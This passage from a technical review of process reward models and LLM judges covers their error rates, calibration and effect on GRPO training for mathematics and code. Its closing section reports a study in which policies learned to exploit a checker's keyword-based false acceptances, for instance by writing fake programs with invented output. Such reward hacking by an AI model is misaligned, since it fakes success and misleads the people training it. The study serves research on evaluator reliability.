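| Llama-3.3-70B, general model | 58.0 | 2.5 | 0.09 |

The weaker general models also erred by accepting nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues describe the Qwen PRMs as far below random guessing at locating errors, but they take chance to be an F1 of 50, which is correct for a yes-or-no verdict and not for picking a step. A guesser that passed half of all solutions and otherwise named one of nine steps at random would score about 10. The PRMs score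 well above that, though their verdicts on individual steps are close to worthless here.

Harder mathematics probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 78.3 to 37.3. The second benchmark also takes its solutions from stronger models and counts more kinds of step as wrong. A PRM that learned to separate true steps from false ones may have had little training in rejecting a true claim that lacks a proof. Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of a 36-billion-parameter open model and found many cases where it accepted a claim that had not been fully proved. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had stated a general claim but proved it only for a single input. In another, a proof by cases left out a case. Some of the gap between the benchmarks is therefore a difference in standards, and the lower score does not measure the PRM's error rate for a trainer who only needs sound arithmetic.

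Longer reasoning improved the verdicts. The F1 of gpt-oss-120B on individual steps (the harmonic mean of the shares of right steps accepted and wrong steps rejected) rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single reading. The effect of the question's form varied by model. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and worked out the first error from those, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, while the 36-billion-parameter model's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

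In 2026, Zhou and colleagues reached 51.1 on Hard2Verify with FARE-20B, an evaluator that its developers had fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 million examples. That score is strong for a 20-billion-parameter model but below GPT-5's 2025 score, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the frontier models of 2026.

*PRMBench* also requires a verdict on every step, but its errors are artificial. A language model inserted mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the result. Pandit and colleagues caution that such mistakes may differ from the ones models make unprompted. Qwen's smaller PRM did poorly on both kinds, with a $J$ of 0.26 on *PRMBench* and 0.15 on Hard2Verify.

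### Strictness and skill

An evaluator can miss errors because it cannot tell wrong steps from right ones, or because it rejects a step only on very strong evidence. Zhou and colleagues call an evaluator's general tendency to accept or reject steps *strictness*. With a PRM, the user can change strictness by moving the threshold. A judge that writes its verdict in words has no threshold to move, so the team looked for something inside the model that controls strictness.

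The work began with mistakes Qwen3-8B made when checking solutions. One solution simplified $(x-16+100)-25$ to $x+44$ instead of $x+59$, and the model repeated the wrong result and approved it. In another, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because it was unsure which side was the length. The model's written reasoning seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached, which suggested that the verdict might be detectable before the reasoning began.

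A language model computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, for each piece of text it processes. Zhou and colleagues used flawed solutions that Qwen3-8B had read 16 times, sometimes catching the error and sometimes accepting every step. The model discusses a solution one paragraph at a time, so they recorded its hidden state at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step. They subtracted the average state before a false acceptance from the average state before a catch to get a direction. Adding that direction to the hidden state during new readings made the model stricter. Adding a second direction, built the same way from sound solutions, made it more lenient.

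On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the model passed up to 33.3% fewer flawed solutions with the strict direction and rejected up to 56.5% fewer sound solutions with the lenient one. When applied to every solution, each direction made the opposite error more common, as would be expected if it changed the model's strictness but not its skill.

Reducing both kinds of error takes extra information about which solutions are likely to be wrong. The team trained a small network to predict from the hidden state whether a whole solution was right, then used the prediction to steer the evaluator towards strictness or leniency. This raised the share of flawed solutions on Hard2Verify in which FARE-20B located the first error from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the share of sound solutions it passed from 76.2% to 81.0%. A majority vote over eight readings passed 87.3% of the sound solutions but located only 28.3%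 of the errors, so it made the evaluator more lenient but no better at finding errors.

Prompts can change how strict an evaluator is just as strongly. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), six models judged olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The models accepted or rejected each proof as a whole, without scoring its steps. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but they rejected so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working line by line may miss structure elsewhere in the proof that resolves an apparent gap. If so, the same could happen to any evaluator that scores steps in isolation.

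Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B ($J$ = 0.53) to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro ($J$ = 0.75). Nearly all of the gap between the smaller open models (20 to 122 billion parameters) and the frontier models came from false acceptances (false negatives in the paper's terminology). The smaller models' false-acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the two groups' average false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent, and the share of proofs that received the same verdict all three times was up to 25% lower.

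Naik and colleagues argue that the smaller models can find the errors but need the right instructions. Many of the false acceptances occurred because a model copied the faulty argument and approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself without mentioning the gap. One of the new prompts makes use of this tendency to fill gaps by instructing the model to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repair. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search for prompts and settled on an ensemble of twelve calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

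On one of the three datasets, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The prompt search used only gpt-oss-120B and proofs from a different dataset, so the prompts are not merely fitted to one test. The comparison with the frontier models is uneven, because the small model had twelve calls and they worked from a single prompt. Still, the ensemble's gains contrast with the votes that failed on Hard2Verify. Repeating one prompt tends to repeat the same oversight, while prompts that look for different faults can catch errors that a single prompt would miss.

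### When wrong steps are rare

Even a skilled evaluator's flags can be mostly false. If 2% of 10,000 steps from solutions with right answers are wrong, an evaluator that catches 70% of those 200 wrong steps makes 140 correct flags. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 right steps, it makes 490 false ones. Only about 22% of its flags then mark real errors, yet its $J$ is 0.65, higher than that of any evaluator in the Hard2Verify table except GPT-5.

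If $w$ is the share of steps that are wrong, $\alpha$ the false-acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{w(1-\alpha)}{w(1-\alpha)+(1-w)\beta}.$$

The next table keeps this evaluator's error rates fixed and changes only $w$. The figures for GSM8K and Omni-MATH are rough estimates based on ProcessBench. Each is the share of right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step, divided by the number of steps per solution (five for GSM8K and eight for Omni-MATH). They include only the first error in each solution.

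| Steps under review | Share wrong | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer solutions, GSM8K | 0.7% | 9% |
| The example above | 2% | 22% |
| Right-answer solutions, Omni-MATH | 6.5% | 49% |
| All solutions in Hard2Verify | 42% | 91% |

This problem doesn't show up in benchmark scores because benchmarks include many errors (about 65% of the solutions in ProcessBench are flawed), and because F1, $J$ and AUC do not depend on how common errors are. For half of its flags to be correct when 2% of steps are wrong, the evaluator would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.4% without missing any more errors. The problem also gets worse in longer solutions, since each additional correct step is another chance for a false alarm.

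*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, provides a real case. Its 150 templates generate problems together with every intermediate value of a correct solution. To validate the benchmark's scoring, experts labeled each step of 300 solutions by five language models. The paper also tests three open PRMs on the same steps. The best PRM had an AUC of 0.825, the same as the evaluator in the example if that evaluator can only output "accept" or "reject". In solutions with right answers, three of every four of the PRM's flags were false, roughly as the example suggests. No threshold made 80% of the flags in such solutions correct when tested on held-out solutions.

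A prompted judge did somewhat better. Of its 15 flags inside right answers, 7 were correct, although so few flags give only a rough estimate. Gull and colleagues also used a program that recomputes every calculation it can read in a solution. When an expert reviewed 189 of its flags on another set of models, 171 were real slips. The program is this precise because it checks only calculations. The team planted 60 errors in which a solution misstated a rule or formula but kept the right numbers, and the program caught none of them. The four judges they tried each labelled at most about a third of these as errors. In the expert-labelled solutions, the program and the judge together found only 36% of the wrong steps behind right answers.

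## Whether an evaluator's scores can be read as probabilities

The error rates in the previous section come from turning each score into a verdict, but some uses depend on the score itself. A developer may want to abandon a solution once its chance of success drops below 10%, or sample more attempts at problems that the policy will probably get wrong. Both plans work only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success.

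### Measuring calibration

Suppose an evaluator gives scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ to $n$ items, and $y_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-y_i)^2.$$

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups the items into bins of similar scores. For each bin $b$, it takes the gap between the average score and the share of items that are right, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items $n_b$ in the bin:

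$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average score}_b-\text{share right}_b\big|.$$

Lower is better for both. The next table shows three invented evaluators that score the same five steps, of which three are right and two are wrong.

| Evaluator | Score of each right step | Score of each wrong step | AUC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
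| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For evaluator A, the Brier score is (3 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.85²) / 5 = 0.29. With bins 0.1 wide, the right steps fall in one bin with a gap of 0.05, and the wrong steps fall in another with a gap of 0.85. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

Evaluator A ranks the steps perfectly, but anyone who reads its scores as probabilities will trust the wrong steps. Evaluator B is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the steps it scores 0.60 are right, but its scores do not separate right steps from wrong ones. An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is therefore no evidence that an evaluator can separate them, whereas the Brier score does penalise B for this failure.

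Evaluator C ranks the steps in the same order as A, so the two would make the same choices in best-of-N selection. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, note that selection needs only the order of the scores. Of the three public PRMs they tested, ReasonEval was already fairly well calibrated and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM was poorly calibrated, but Qwen's PRM selected answers more accurately. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solves 75.6% of MATH-500 in a single attempt. Selecting among 64 attempts with Qwen's PRM raised accuracy to 86.4%, while selecting with ReasonEval lowered it to 62.8%.

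### How far scores overstate success

The probability of reaching a correct answer depends on the policy that continues the solution as well as on the current step. After "45 pens are left" in the pens problem, a strong policy might finish correctly 95% of the time and a weak one 50%. A PRM receives only the problem and the steps, so it gives the same score whichever policy continues, and that score cannot be right for both.

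Park and colleagues measured success probabilities separately for six policies of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each policy wrote eight solutions per problem and then continued each solution eight times from every step. The team treated the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the true success probability and compared it with the score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. The test problems were MATH-500 and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which are harder. The table shows single-attempt accuracy and the ECE before and after the repair described below.

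| Policy | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 → 0.08 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 → 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 → 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 → 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 → 0.07 |
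| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 → 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 → 0.10 |

Most of the error was overestimation. On AIME, overestimates made up 97% to 99% of the Brier score. The noise from measuring a probability with eight continuations is as likely to make it too low as too high, so it cannot explain an error that is almost entirely overestimation.

Park and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that overestimation grows as policies get weaker and problems get harder. Harder problems raised the error for five of the six policies. Weaker policies clearly have larger errors on MATH-500, but on AIME this order nearly reverses, and the policy that solves the most problems has the largest error. One possible reason is that the PRM detects the smallest model's mistakes and gives them low scores, while the distilled models write plausible solutions that still fail.

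Some of this overestimation comes from the Qwen team training its PRM on correctness labels. A sound first step on an AIME problem should score near 1 for correctness, even if a 1-billion-parameter policy will almost certainly fail later. The Math-Shepherd PRM was trained on completions instead, and it also overestimated success. Its labels are biased upward because they mark a step "right" if any completion succeeds, so a step with a true success probability of 20% is labeled "right" 83% of the time.

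To repair the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM on each policy's measured success rates, using 500 problems from the MATH training set. They replaced its single output with three, which estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. This method is called *quantile regression*. If the output for percentile $\beta$ is $r$ and the measured success rate is $p$, the loss is

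$$\beta\,\max(0,\,p-r)+(1-\beta)\,\max(0,\,r-p).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, an overestimate of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.18, while an underestimate of the same size produces a loss of only 0.02. Training therefore lowers the output until only about one true value in ten lies below it.

With the 50th percentile as the score, ECE fell for every policy on both sets. It was nearly perfect for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, at 0.004, but that policy almost never solves an AIME problem, so a constant score of zero would do about as well. A variant of ECE that weights every bin equally fell only from 0.46 to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, so the few high scores that remained were still unreliable.

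Simpler corrections apply one formula to every score. *Temperature scaling*, for example, divides the PRM's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Such methods often helped with weak policies on MATH-500, where nearly all scores were too high, but worked poorly on AIME. A score of 0.9 may need a small correction on an easy problem and a large one on a hard problem, but a formula that uses only the score must correct both by the same amount. The fine-tuned PRM can correct them differently because it also takes the problem as input.

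### What overconfidence costs

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the number it needs for a chance $C$ of at least one right answer follows from the same arithmetic as the any-success rule:

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 95% chance, a stated probability of 0.6 calls for 4 attempts. If the true probability is 0.2, the policy needs 14, and 4 attempts include a right answer only 59% of the time. The opposite mistake wastes computation but does not reduce accuracy. If the evaluator states 0.2 and the truth is 0.6, the policy makes 14 attempts where 4 would have been enough.

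Even scores that are right on average can lead to too few attempts. Suppose half of a group of problems have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, and the evaluator scores them all 0.6. Four attempts find a right answer almost every time on the easier half but only 76% of the time on the harder half, or 88% overall. Park and colleagues therefore set the number of attempts from the 10th percentile.

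They tested this with a target of 99% and at most 64 attempts per problem. The PRM scored only the problem, before the policy had written any steps. The original scores were so high that the rule allotted about one attempt per MATH-500 problem, whichever policy was used. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the problems, about the same as with a single attempt, compared with 47.6% with all 64. With the repaired scores, it used 41 attempts on average and solved 46.2%. Qwen2.5-7B used only 15 and solved 83.7%, compared with 85.4% with all 64. On AIME, the rule allotted more than 90% of the maximum even with the repaired scores, so it saved few attempts.

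Some of the improvement comes from using a deliberately low estimate rather than from calibration. The low estimate does not explain all of it, because when the team used the 90th percentile instead, accuracy often stayed reasonably high while the number of attempts fell. The formula assumes that the evaluator always recognises a right answer among the attempts, but real evaluators do not always do so.

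### When the policy changes

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error of a success prediction into two parts. Let $q_1$ be the success probability of the completer that supplied the PRM's training labels, $q_2$ that of the policy now in use, and $r$ the PRM's score for the same partial solution. Then

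$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

The first part is the evaluator's own error, and the second comes from the change of policy. If, after step 2 of the pens problem, a completer succeeds 90% of the time, a weaker policy succeeds 50% of the time, and the PRM's score is 0.85, then that score is 0.35 too high for the weaker policy. The PRM's own error is −0.05, and the change of policy adds 0.40. Better training on the completer's labels could remove only the −0.05, which would raise the overestimate to 0.40.

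Qiao and colleagues tested how unfamiliar problems and a different policy affect the scores of an 8-billion-parameter PRM that reads images as well as text. On new problems from a source included in its training data, the PRM's errors varied but centred on zero. On geometry problems from a source left out of training, the errors were much larger. When they then measured success with a 2-billion-parameter policy, the PRM's scores were too high even on a familiar type of problem. The bias was larger on an unfamiliar type, but that test changed both the problems and the policy, so it cannot separate their effects.

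The split implies that a fixed PRM's calibration will drift as a policy trains. For example, the PRM might score a partial solution 0.65 when the completer succeeds from it 60% of the time.

| Stage of training | Policy's success probability | Evaluator's own error | Change of policy | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Middle | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
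| Late | 0.90 | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The PRM goes from overestimating success to underestimating it, even though the PRM itself does not change. A calibration test from the start of training would therefore be out of date by the end. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic rather than from an observed training run, because Park and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues used their PRMs only to select answers.

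Keeping the scores calibrated would require measuring success again with the current policy, which takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues' procedure would need 320,000 continuations each time for 500 problems with eight solutions per problem and ten steps per solution.

An evaluator that scores correctness avoids the second part of the error, because the truth of a step does not depend on the policy. Its calibration can still change, because the policy changes how common right answers are. Suppose a judge's scores are calibrated on a set where 36% of answers are right. On harder problems where only 17% are right, an answer it scores 0.70 is right only 46% of the time, even if the judge separates right from wrong answers just as well as before. If the policy improves and more than 36% of answers are right, a score of 0.70 becomes too low.

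### Evaluators that report how sure they are

A PRM may give 0.75 to two partial solutions, one of a familiar kind and one unlike anything in its training data. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, propose BetaPRM, which outputs a second number to distinguish such cases. The first number, $\mu$, is the predicted success probability. The second, the *concentration* $\kappa$, measures how firmly the PRM holds that prediction. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the possible success probabilities, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation

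$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

At $\mu=0.75$, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.19, and a concentration of 100 gives 0.04.

BetaPRM learns both the prediction $\mu$ and the concentration $\kappa$ from counts, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations. An ordinary PRM would use 12/16 as its target, although another 16 continuations might give 10 or 14 successes. BetaPRM's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that its curve assigns to the count. When the curve is centred far from the observed fraction, a narrow curve gives a larger loss than a wide one, so the PRM learns to output a low concentration where it tends to be wrong. Training also adds a penalty, $|\mu-K/N|\,\kappa$ for $K$ successes in $N$ continuations, which discourages high concentration when $\mu$ is far from the observed fraction. This penalty adjusts only $\kappa$, so it does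 not pull $\mu$ towards the noisy fraction.

Li and colleagues trained BetaPRMs on four base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on visual mathematics problems. Each PRM chose among 16 solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter policy, scoring them by the average of $\mu$ over the steps minus a penalty for every step with a large $\sigma$. The second output helped with choosing solutions, with accuracy averaged over four benchmarks 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with ordinary PRMs trained on the same data. It did not make the PRMs noticeably better at finding errors, as the F1 for telling right steps from wrong ones at a fixed threshold was between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher.

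The team also used $\sigma$ to decide when to stop sampling. The policy generates a few solutions and stops if the best one's lower confidence limit is above every other solution's upper limit. Otherwise, it returns to a weak or uncertain step in a competing solution and rewrites from there. This method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher. Accuracy was lower on every benchmark when the team replaced the learned $\sigma$ with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which an ordinary PRM can supply, so the concentration added information beyond the score.

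BetaPRM learns the concentration entirely from the completer's counts, so the concentration cannot show that the policy has changed. Qiao and colleagues' BayesianPRM addresses both parts of the error. It puts several small output layers, or *heads*, on one language model, and each head makes its own prediction. A separate network, trained on held-out problems, gives more weight to the heads that best predict the observed counts for each kind of partial solution. A second step then shifts weight towards the lower predictions by multiplying each head's weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta_2}$, where $r_m$ is the head's prediction and $\beta_2$ sets the strength.

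Suppose three heads predict 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with equal weights, and $\beta_2$ is 0.2. Their average is 0.70 before the second step and 0.58 after it. If all three had predicted 0.9, the result would still be 0.9. The correction therefore depends on the heads disagreeing and uses no information about the policy. It lowers the score by the same amount for a weak policy, where the correction is needed, and for a policy that has overtaken the completer, where the score may already be too low.

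Qiao and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks that combine images with text. The policy and the model underlying the PRMs each had 8 billion parameters. They measured calibration on 1,000 partial solutions per benchmark, using 16 continuations of each. The table shows averages over the benchmarks.

| Evaluator | Brier | ECE | Accuracy choosing among 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
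| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM chose slightly better solutions than the ordinary PRM, but its success predictions were less well calibrated. BayesianPRM did best on all three measures, but its scores still differed from the measured success rates by 19 points on average, so it isn't safe to read them as probabilities. A majority vote over the 16 solutions reached 54.3%, so the gains from any of these PRMs are small. Neither group tested its evaluator as a reward for training.

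### A calibrated judge as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did train a policy. Their evaluator is a 27-billion-parameter judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. It reads a whole answer and, without writing anything, outputs a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question such as whether the final answer is correct. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because judges tend to favour an option for its position. They then adjust the probability $p$ with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$:

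$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ here is the logistic function. They fitted the constants on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed during training.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with a variant of GRPO on 5,584 MATH problems. Only the reward changed between training runs. One comparison used a judge with the same 27-billion-parameter base model, prompt and calibration procedure, but a standard way of reading its probabilities. All the rewards in the next table are for whole answers.

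| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy after 100 training steps | ECE on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

FuturixAI's judge matched the answer key without seeing it, and the random reward's small gain rules out that any reward would have worked. The judge's calibration also held up as the policy changed, since its average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy. But the table does not show that better calibration produced a better policy. The comparison judge had nearly twice the calibration error, yet its policy was only 1.3 points behind, and with one training run per reward, that difference could be due to chance. FuturixAI's judge also ranked answers better, so even a clear lead could have come from ranking. The judges may also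 have had little room to differ, because in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong.

The scores were less reliable on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran another 50 training steps from the original policy on the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge's mean probability of a right answer was 0.28, but the true accuracy was 0.17. The two constants had been fitted on a set in which 36% of answers were right. That difference in accuracy would explain why the scores were too high on the hard problems, where a smaller share of answers was right, and slightly too low on the full set, where the policy solved most problems.

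The hard-problem run also gave credit for steps. The judge estimated where the first error was, and from this came $g$, the expected share of the solution before the error. For the pens solution with 45 ÷ 3 = 16 at step 3 of 4, a judge certain of the error's location would give $g=0.5$. The reward was

$$r+(1-r)\times 0.5\,g,$$

so a certainly wrong answer that went wrong halfway would still earn 0.25. To check the error locations, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the policy restart 800 failed solutions. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from just before the flagged step and 6.9% from just after it, while a randomly chosen step made no difference.

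After this training, the policy solved 74.1% of MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same hard problems with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, though it is within chance variation. Overconfidence was also only one influence on the reward. Right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong answers 0.41, and much of that 0.41 was probably step credit. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted only 65% of right answers, so it underrated many of them even though it overrated the set as a whole. Step credit alone does not seem to have held the policy back, because a run that combined it with the answer key reached 75.7%.

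The judge's calibration also varied by subject. Of the answers it scored above 0.9 before the adjustment, 87% to 94% were right in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% to 76% in programming and graduate-level science. On programming, refitting the two constants with 100 labelled answers cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. On the steps in ProcessBench, refitting with 100 labelled solutions cut the judge's ECE from 0.073 to 0.011 and brought that of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM to 0.012. Those figures are for correctness, on test problems from the same benchmark as the labels. Park and colleagues' results on AIME show that such a simple correction can work poorly when the problems become harder.

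## How scoring errors change the policy update

GRPO computes advantages by comparing solutions to the same problem, so an evaluator's error affects the policy update only if it changes those advantages. Even a large error can cancel in the comparison, and a tiny one can change the advantages as much as a real difference in quality would.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

The easiest case to analyse is an evaluator that gives whole answers a reward of 1 or 0 and makes random mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what such mistakes do to GRPO. Let $\alpha$ be the false-acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false-alarm rate. Right answers then have an average reward of $1-\beta$ and wrong answers an average reward of $\alpha$. The difference is $1-\alpha-\beta$, which is $J$. Subtracting the group's mean from every reward leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing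 by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the gap between the average advantages:

$$\text{average advantage if right}-\text{average advantage if wrong}=\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

If a share $w$ of the policy's answers is wrong, the evaluator accepts a share $q=(1-w)(1-\beta)+w\alpha$ of all answers. In a large group, the standard deviation is then $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

Suppose half the answers are wrong, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 and the false-acceptance rate is 0.1. Then $J$ is 0.7, the evaluator accepts 45% of answers, and $\sigma$ is 0.497. The gap is 0.7 / 0.497 = 1.41. A perfect evaluator would accept 50%, so $\sigma$ would be 0.5 and the gap 2.00. The next table repeats the calculation for easier and harder problems.

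| Evaluator | 10% of answers wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| False acceptance 0.1, false alarms 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.86 |
| False acceptance 0.2, false alarms 0.1 | 1.86 | 1.41 | 1.58 |

The two imperfect evaluators have the same $J$, but false acceptances shrink the gap more on hard problems, where most answers are wrong. False alarms do more damage on easy problems.

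Rad and colleagues then follow the share of wrong answers through training. With a small learning rate $\eta$, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2.$$

One factor of $w(1-w)$ arises because the policy learns by comparing right and wrong answers, so it must produce both. The second arises because a given change in the policy's log-odds moves a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1. Only $J$ can change the sign of the expression. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers disappear over time. If it is zero, the policy drifts at random, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome, and they estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when $J$ is 0.5.

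The paper's formulas imply that the slowdown grows during training. With perfect rewards, $\sigma$ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which enlarges the advantages and keeps learning going. Late in training, the share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. Any false alarms keep $\sigma$ above zero, so the share falls only as $1/t$. Cutting the share to a tenth multiplies the total training time by about 3.2 with perfect rewards and by 10 with false alarms.

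Noise can also affect the final accuracy if training penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself, as GRPO usually does. The policy settles where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty. A lower $J$ weakens the effect of the rewards, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy.

### The coding experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter policy, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each whole program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the verdicts with chosen probabilities. Training used groups of eight answers and no penalty for drift. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems solved in one attempt, averaged over five runs. The untrained policy solved about 12.8%.

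| $J$ | False acceptance | False alarms | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative, as the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind the clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy rewards eventually reach the same accuracy. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is much larger than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues point out that the software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit, which may have lowered the effective $J$ as answers got longer.

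The two runs at $J=0.3$ differ in the direction that the gap formula predicts. For large groups, on a problem where 87% of answers are wrong (roughly the policy's starting average), the gap is 1.56 with false alarms only and 0.68 with false acceptances only. In groups of eight, the evaluator with only false alarms would reject all eight answers 73% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from such groups. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the gaps are 0.75 and 0.60, which fits the modest difference in the results. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to their late-training rates, but those rates favour the evaluator with only false acceptances, which did worse.

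### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to accept any wrong answer and that its error rates stay fixed. Real evaluators accept some kinds of wrong answer far more often than others, and training makes those kinds more common.

An evaluator might make no mistakes except that it accepts every answer containing a certain phrase. If 5% of the policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, $J$ is 0.95, which looks nearly perfect. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets the same advantage as a right one, so the update makes both more probable. If the phrase is easier to learn than the mathematics, it may soon appear in 90% of wrong answers, which would lower $J$ to 0.10.

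In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of this kind to an otherwise perfect checker of whole answers. They then trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

Random errors only delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues had found. A rule that rejected correct answers containing a particular formatting symbol also only delayed learning, because the policy stopped using the symbol and then received correct rewards. Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the true value, its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with clean rewards.

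The checker also accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy learned to start its answers with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy levelled off. When the keyword was "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a program followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The simple theory predicts that accuracy falls only when $J$ is negative, but $J$ could not be negative here. The checker never rejected a right answer, so $J$ was one minus the false-acceptance rate. The theory missed the collapse because it treats all wrong answers as one group, while the update rewarded a style of writing in which right answers were rare.

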